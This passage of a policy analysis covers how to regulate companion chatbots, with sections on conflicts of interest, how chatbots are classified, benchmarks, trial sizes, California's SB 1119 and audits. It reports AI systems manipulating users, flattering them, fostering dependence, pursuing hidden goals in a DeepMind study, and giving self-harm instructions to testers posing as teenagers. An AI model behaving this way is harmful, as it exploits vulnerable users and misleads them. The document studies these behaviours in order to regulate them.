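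A North Carolina bill, SB 624, would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot platforms, but it is not among the companion chatbot laws that states have passed. ITIF objects that the duty is vague, that courts have not defined it, and that platforms might respond by restricting access for everyone. Goutbeek proposes a more specific duty of care. Providers of systems that people use for emotional support would have to involve clinicians in the design, monitor outcomes, avoid making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and help users move elsewhere if the service closed. A provider that did not want these duties would have to discourage people from using its chatbot for health.

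### A savings product with a hidden payment

Financial regulators have decades of experience with conflicts of interest. Suppose a woman tells a general assistant that she has $10,000 to put away for five years. The assistant recommends a bond fund whose seller pays the assistant's provider $150 for each new customer. The fund charges 1.2% a year, although a nearly identical fund charges 0.2%. The more expensive fund costs her about $100 more each year, or $500 over five years if her balance stays the same.

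| Who recommends the fund | Can they keep the $150? | What else must they do? |
|---|---|---|
| US investment adviser | Yes, with full disclosure and her informed consent | Serve her best interest |
| US broker | Yes, with disclosure | Consider costs and alternatives, and not put their own interest first |
| EU adviser who claims to be independent | No, they must pass it on to her | Check that the fund suits her |
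| UK financial adviser | No | Check that the fund suits her |
| Chatbot provider under general consumer law alone | Usually, if it discloses the payment | Not mislead her |

An adviser's duties may already apply to some chatbots. In the United States, anyone whose business is giving paid advice about securities can count as an investment adviser. Automated services known as robo-advisers already register and owe fiduciary duties, so software can operate under these rules. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters were exempt, but advice based on a person's own savings and plans is personal. A provider could still argue that it sells a general tool, although that would be harder to maintain if fund sellers paid it to send them customers.

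The rules depend on the product as well as the adviser. The investment adviser rules would not normally apply if the assistant recommended an ordinary bank savings account, because the account is not a security. The woman might lose the same amount in interest but have much less protection. A rule on paid recommendations by chatbots could close this gap by covering every product.

Disclosure would probably not be enough, as the labels in the e-book experiment suggest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can even make human advice worse. Some advisers in its experiment earned more when other people overestimated the value of a jar of coins. They exaggerated more if they had to disclose this conflict, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A model may not react to disclosure as these advisers did, but its users could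 also discount its advice too little.

It would be safer to follow the British rule and ban payments for recommendations within a chatbot's answers. Separate, labelled advertisements could continue. Goutbeek wrote in April 2026 that no major provider was putting sponsored content directly into answers, so lawmakers could impose the ban before companies came to depend on the income.

The broader best-interest duty is harder to apply to chatbots. A regulator can compare two funds by cost and risk, but has no similar way to decide how many hours a widower should spend with a companion chatbot. Financial advisers must also learn about a client's circumstances before making a recommendation, and this more modest duty would be easier to apply. A chatbot that followed it would ask an angry employee about her savings and notice period before advising her to resign.

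## What test should decide a chatbot's class, and can it be measured?

The hardest chatbot to classify is a general assistant that its provider sells for work but that a user gradually starts to confide in. A class based on the provider's stated purpose would not cover it. A class based on features would cover it from launch, while one based on harm would cover it only after the user had come to depend on it. Regulators can test such a chatbot's behaviour fairly cheaply, but finding out whether that behaviour hurts people can take thousands of participants.

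### One assistant, five bases

Suppose an accountant starts using a general-purpose assistant in January to tidy spreadsheets. In March he asks it how to word an email to his brother after a quarrel. By June he is telling it about his marriage, and by October he talks to it for an hour every night and no longer calls his brother. The provider has always advertised the assistant as a productivity tool, and the software hasn't changed since January.

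| Basis | Does it cover this assistant? | From when? | How could a provider avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | No | Never, unless the provider promotes companionship | Advertise only productivity |
| Features | Yes, if the law asks what the assistant can do | Launch | Remove a listed feature, or switch it off by default |
| Effects | Yes, if someone can show that it made him dependent | October at the earliest | Collect no data on dependence, or blame his marriage |
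| Type of user | Not if the class protects only children | Never | Ban children on paper and check ages badly |
| Scale | Yes, if the service is big enough | When it passes the threshold, whatever he talks about | Count users narrowly |

A test based on intended purpose gives providers the most certainty, because they can work out a chatbot's class before launch. But it also rewards them for not saying how people really use the product. A regulator could look beyond the advertising. Fraser and colleagues point out that OpenAI's chief executive has said ChatGPT may "act like a friend". They argue that companion laws should clearly cover general assistants, because many of the most dramatic cases of harm involved these assistants.

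A test based on features can cover the accountant in time, but it also covers millions of people who only want help with spreadsheets. Covering them matters little if the class brings a duty to accept a user's goodbye, but it matters a great deal if the class brings identity checks. Such a test may also become less useful because, as *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes, companions and assistants increasingly run on the same kind of software. The paper argues that a companion is set apart by its relational purpose and the settings that serve it. In the accountant's case, that purpose is his own, and the provider never stated it.

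Evidence of a chatbot's effects comes too late to decide who must follow a rule at launch, though it is the best reason to change the rule afterwards. Age is easier to define but leaves out the accountant. Fraser and colleagues prefer to treat vulnerability as depending on a person's circumstances, including isolation and access to support, so the accountant might count as vulnerable in October but not in January.

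Scale is a poor guide to danger, since a small app can have very dependent users, but it better indicates which providers can afford expensive duties. A law could therefore use a chatbot's features to decide which providers must follow simple rules of conduct, and scale to decide which of them must also pay for large trials.

### Classifying by use, role or depth

Goutbeek would classify a system by how people use it in practice, because many who come to rely on one as a friend or therapist began by using it for ordinary work. This test would cover the accountant at about the right time, in June. But the provider would have to analyse everyone's conversations to notice that his had changed, and it could avoid the classification by not analysing them.

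OpenAI already does something similar in emergencies. Fraser and colleagues describe how it moves users to a less emotive model when it detects severe distress. The company says the hard part is detecting distress reliably, and a conversation that drifts slowly from spreadsheets to marriage is probably harder to detect than a crisis.

*Frictionless Love* (2026) proposes tiers based on a companion chatbot's role. Developers would declare the role they intend, and regulators would set stricter rules for high-risk roles such as romance. The paper analysed 248,830 Reddit posts and found that people report different benefits and signs of addiction depending on the companion's role, such as friend or romantic partner. The posts come from people who chose to write about their companions, so they can't show how common each problem is. A declared role also has the same weakness as a declared purpose,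 since the accountant's provider would declare "assistant".

*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) grades systems by how deep a relationship their design features allow. It puts code assistants and adaptive learning software at the bottom and Replika and Character.AI at the top. Each feature counts toward the grade, so an assistant would rise through the tiers as its provider added memory or a persona. But the top tier also depends on explicit companion design, which the accountant's assistant lacks.

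A regulator could also classify what happens in conversations rather than the product. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) distinguishes signs of emotional overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging or replacing other people with the chatbot, from damage to a person's relationships. In real conversations, the damage was much rarer than the signs and did not consistently follow any one of them. A law that treated every such sign as harm would therefore be wrong about most of the people it flagged.

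### A general duty instead of a class

Fraser and colleagues argue that current laws focus on particular risks and miss the larger problem of the power a company gains over people who rely on it emotionally. They call for relational accountability, which would add an open-ended duty of care to specific rules on content, relationships and oversight. Providers would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests.

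The proposal covers only providers of companion chatbots, so someone would still have to decide which chatbots are companions. Extending the duty to every chatbot provider would make that decision unnecessary. By June, a court could ask whether the accountant's provider had taken reasonable care without first deciding whether his chatbot was a companion or a productivity tool. American consumer law already applies regardless of what a company calls its product.

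Critics usually object that nobody knows in advance what such a duty requires, and ITIF raises the same objection to a duty of loyalty. Fraser and colleagues accept that providers will press for detail. They say that similar pressure turned Britain's plan for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules, and that following those rules protects a company from liability. They would let regulators and industry write guidance together, but a provider that followed all of it could still be in breach. Courts would limit the duty through familiar ideas such as reasonableness.

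California's legislators recently considered a duty of this kind but replaced it with specific duties in the final law, SB 1119. An earlier version of the children's safety bill would have required providers to ensure that a companion chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to minors, according to bill summaries published by CalMatters (2026).

### What over-regulation could cost

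ITIF says companions give people a safe place to try out sides of their personality they would hide in real life, offer pupils tutoring without judgement, and are available when friends and family are not. It compares fears of addiction to earlier fears about television and video games. It argues that banning minors takes these benefits from all of them, while some get round the ban by using their parents' details or software that hides their location.

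The trials support part of this argument, because some people feel less lonely after talking to a companion. Goutbeek adds that the value of a companion depends on what it replaces. If the accountant would otherwise have rung his brother, he has lost that conversation. If he would have spent the hour on social media, the chatbot may have helped.

This is a strong argument against banning a whole class of product, but a weak one against rules of conduct, since the accountant would lose very little if his assistant had to let him leave when he said goodbye. ITIF itself considers clear disclosures and limits on gambling-like rewards much more reasonable than bans.

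Industry groups had narrower complaints about SB 1119. *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected that a bill about children seemed to create duties towards adults, and called defining harm one of the most important and difficult tasks. The final law counts emotional harm only if it is severe and foreseeable in a "reasonable child". This standard gives companies more certainty, but it could exclude unusually fragile children, who may need the law most.

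### What benchmarks measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with rules for scoring the replies. Its 660 prompts are meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour: favouring the provider's brand, fostering a false friendship to retain the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while claiming to summarise or rephrase it. The researchers gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three of those models also judged all the replies.

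On average, 48% of replies contained the behaviour that the prompt was meant to provoke. That doesn't mean that half of ordinary conversations are manipulative, because the researchers chose prompts that invited it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but their scores show why an average is a poor basis for a legal class:

| Model | Average of all six | Fostering a false friendship | Sycophancy |
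|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33% | 84% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 65% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61% | 97% | 24% |

Claude 3 Opus had a much better average score than GPT-4 but tried to befriend users more often. The friendship score would be mainly what matters for a law on companions, but a provider would advertise the average.

The measured rate of sycophancy depends just as much on how it is defined. DarkBench found sycophancy in 13% of replies across all models, whereas the 11 models in Cheng's study sided 51% of the time with people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. DarkBench measured dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing views, while Cheng measured whether a model took the user's side in a quarrel. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) offers a psychometrically validated measure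 that could help regulators and providers use the word in the same way.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested companion-like behaviour directly. From 53 detailed Reddit posts, they drew 31 user behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had language models write 368 messages expressing them. Another model scored four systems' replies. All four systems encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. For example, when told that it was the only one who truly understood the user, Google's Gemma-3 replied that this brightened its day, "in a manner of speaking".

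Kaffee and colleagues conclude that chatbots' boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable, but their results vary by model. Claude 4 Sonnet set few boundaries in response to messages about grief, loneliness or mental illness, while OpenAI's o3-mini set more. Their INTIMA benchmark also counts follow-up questions that prolong a conversation as a way of retaining users, although good listeners ask such questions too.

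Both benchmarks test one message at a time, which would miss most of what happened to the accountant. Newer ones go further:

- *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies INTIMA's categories to a series of personal disclosures and uses three models as judges. All three gave different answers in only about 1.6% of cases. That shows the judges are fairly consistent, but they could still share the same mistake.
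- *CoMPASS* (2026) simulates users who are cut off from other people and almost totally dependent on the chatbot. Encouraging such a user is wrong whether or not companions are good for most people, so the test avoids that dispute. It would not pick up the accountant in June.
- *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of whether a chatbot uses pet names, claims feelings about the user or encourages secrecy from parents. It compares ten models' replies to adults and to teenagers, which suits laws that protect only minors.

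Providers can game any published test by training on it. Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to train manipulative behavior out of models. That may improve the models, but a good score afterwards shows less about how the models handle prompts outside the test. Scores also depend on which model is the judge. Google's Gemini rated brand bias in Google's models more leniently than the other two judges did.

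Goutbeek proposes independent testing modelled on Euro NCAP, the programme that crash-tests new cars and publishes safety ratings. Testers could keep some prompts secret and change them regularly. They could also test the finished app, with its memory and private system prompt, which DarkBench could not do systematically. Goutbeek cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. Within two minutes ChatGPT had explained how to self-harm, and after 65 minutes it wrote a suicide plan.

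### Do the scores predict what happens to people?

The best evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which tested its own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and a control group read information cards. The researchers counted manipulative techniques in the conversations and measured whether people changed their beliefs, made a commitment or put money behind their choice.

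The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. Results also differed by topic and country. A benchmark score from American conversations about politics may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same model affects an Indian user's savings.

Counting the wrong behaviour can put products in the wrong order. People in Kirk's trial became most attached to moderately warm chatbots, but a test that penalised gushing would mark the most gushing chatbot as worse.

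Akbulut and colleagues defend testing a chatbot's behaviour anyway, because developers can observe it reliably before launch and because they regard manipulation as wrong even when it fails. They also point out that researchers can't ethically cause the significant harm that the EU's AI Act requires for a ban. A benchmark can therefore show whether a provider has broken a rule against pleading with users, but not whether its chatbot causes significant harm.

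### How many people a trial needs

Measuring harm directly requires a randomised trial, and small average effects require large ones. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations (SD). The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, the 0.84 sets the power, and the 2 is there because chance affects both groups' averages.

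A provider that wants to know whether an update makes users lonelier needs 16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600 people per group, or 3,200 in all, to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people, which is 16 ÷ 0.05² = 6,400 per group, or 12,800 in all. If a quarter of participants drop out, the provider has to recruit about 2,130 per group to finish with 1,600. Measuring loneliness at the start reduces the number of people needed, and can roughly halve it if people's first and last scores are closely related.

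Even an effect of 0.05 SD can harm many people when a chatbot is widely used. More than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT, according to Goutbeek. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 2.3% are in serious trouble. If an update made everyone 0.05 SD lonelier, that share would rise to about 2.6%, or some 280,000 more people. The change would be too small for any individual to notice or for a panel of a few hundred testers to detect.

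Rare harms are even harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A group of 1,600 typical users would include two or three such people. A study would need about 16,000 people per group to detect an update that doubled the rate.

These figures also matter when a trial finds no harm. By the simple rule, a trial the size of Kirk's, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 SD or more. Kirk's trial found no difference in emotional or social health, but that doesn't rule out a smaller effect. A provider could exploit this by testing an update on 100 people per group, which reliably detects only effects of 0.4 SD or more, then announcing that it found no significant harm. Regulators could prevent this by making providers state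 in advance the smallest effect their trial could reliably detect.

Before launch, a provider can realistically test for bad behaviour and large effects. A four-week trial with thousands of people is possible for a major new model but would rarely be practical for every update. It would also miss dependence that takes six months to develop.

### California's risk assessments and audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It is officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. Even so, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), defines a companion chatbot as California's earlier law does, so it probably covers general assistants.

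From 1 July 2027, a provider that allows child users must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise any evaluation of each listed harm, describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks the provider consulted. A provider that used only public benchmarks must explain why. The provider must then take reasonable measures against the risks it found.

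The law also sets rules that a regulator can check directly. By default, a child may talk to a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and push notifications and memory across conversations are off. Only a parent can change these settings. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, encouraging emotional reliance or flattering a child excessively.

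A provider must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later, and then one every two years. The auditor examines whether the provider has suitable policies, follows them and has tested its safeguards. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The state attorney general receives a summary, and the public gets a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

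An audit could reveal that a company never tested its safeguards or ignored its own results. It would not necessarily show whether children were better off, and providers have several ways to weaken the process:

- **Choosing easy tests.** The law sets no pass mark. The phrase "any evaluation" could also let a provider argue that it need only summarise the tests it chose to run.
- **Calling an update minor.** A substantial modification is one that "materially changes" what a chatbot does or how well it performs. A provider might say that a warmer tone does neither.
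- **Finding no extra risk.** Between the regular audits, a modification needs an audit before release only if the provider's own assessment shows an increased risk to children.
- **Staying below the threshold.** Until 2032, companies with annual revenue under $500 million need no audit. Character.AI earned about $5.3 million in August 2026, or some $64 million a year at that rate, so one of the best-known companion apps would be exempt.

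The law also leaves a gap in 2027. It deletes the earlier law's special duties towards known minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The deletion appears to take effect on 1 January, six months before most of the replacements. The law does almost nothing for the accountant, because its risk assessments and audits concern only children.

### Incident reports and staged release

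Trials miss rare disasters, but incident reports can catch some of them. SB 1119 requires providers to accept reports directly from outsiders about risks to children. By 2028 the attorney general must also open a public channel for complaints, which matters because a company has little reason to publicise complaints against itself.

Reports can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but not how common it is, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A company could hide its reporting form or decide that a death had nothing to do with the chatbot. Some duties under SB 1119, including keeping records of relevant conversations for at least three years, can depend on the provider knowing that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of those conversations, which gives the provider a reason not to find out. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners record chatbot use, which would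 provide data that companies don't control.

Staged release means giving an update to a small, randomly chosen share of users before everyone else. It makes large trials much easier. An app with 10 million users could give an update to 1% of them and compare those 100,000 people with others who still had the old version. The provider could see whether the users with the update used the app later at night or returned more often after saying goodbye. To learn whether they were lonelier, it would have to ask them, and those who answered might not be typical.

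A provider could game a staged release by ending the first stage after a week, before dependence could develop, or by judging success on satisfaction scores. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, for example, did well with the small group of users who tried it. A regulator could require a longer first stage for changes to memory or personality, and ask the provider to choose its measures of harm beforehand. The provider should also tell people they are in an experiment and let them leave.

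### Studying conversations without exposing them

Of these sources, only conversation logs could have shown that the accountant gradually went from asking about spreadsheets to confiding in the chatbot every night. Logs are also the most sensitive source, and the EU's rules on researcher access, which apply only to the largest services, may not give outsiders access to private conversations. Researchers could learn from logs without receiving them by sending their analysis to the provider, running it on the company's computers under supervision and taking away only totals. Adding a little random noise to those totals, a technique called differential privacy, makes it very hard to tell whether any particular person is in the data. Users could also donate their own logs, as those in Moore's study did.

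*From Reliance to Overreliance* suggests that such analysis could work, because software could detect most signs of overreliance in real conversations. The signs appeared in many relationships but only occasionally in each. Researchers would therefore need to sample whole histories, because a random set of single conversations would mostly show the accountant asking for help with spreadsheets.

Even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are heavily attached, a program that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Researchers who know the error rates can correct the total count of attached users, but a provider that intervened with everyone flagged would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

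Providers could also influence the result by deleting old logs, choosing which users to include or setting the threshold so high that few people count as dependent. An independent auditor could draw the sample and check the software against hand-labelled conversations. Trained reviewers would then have to read private messages, so the sample should be small and, where possible, come from users who agree to take part.
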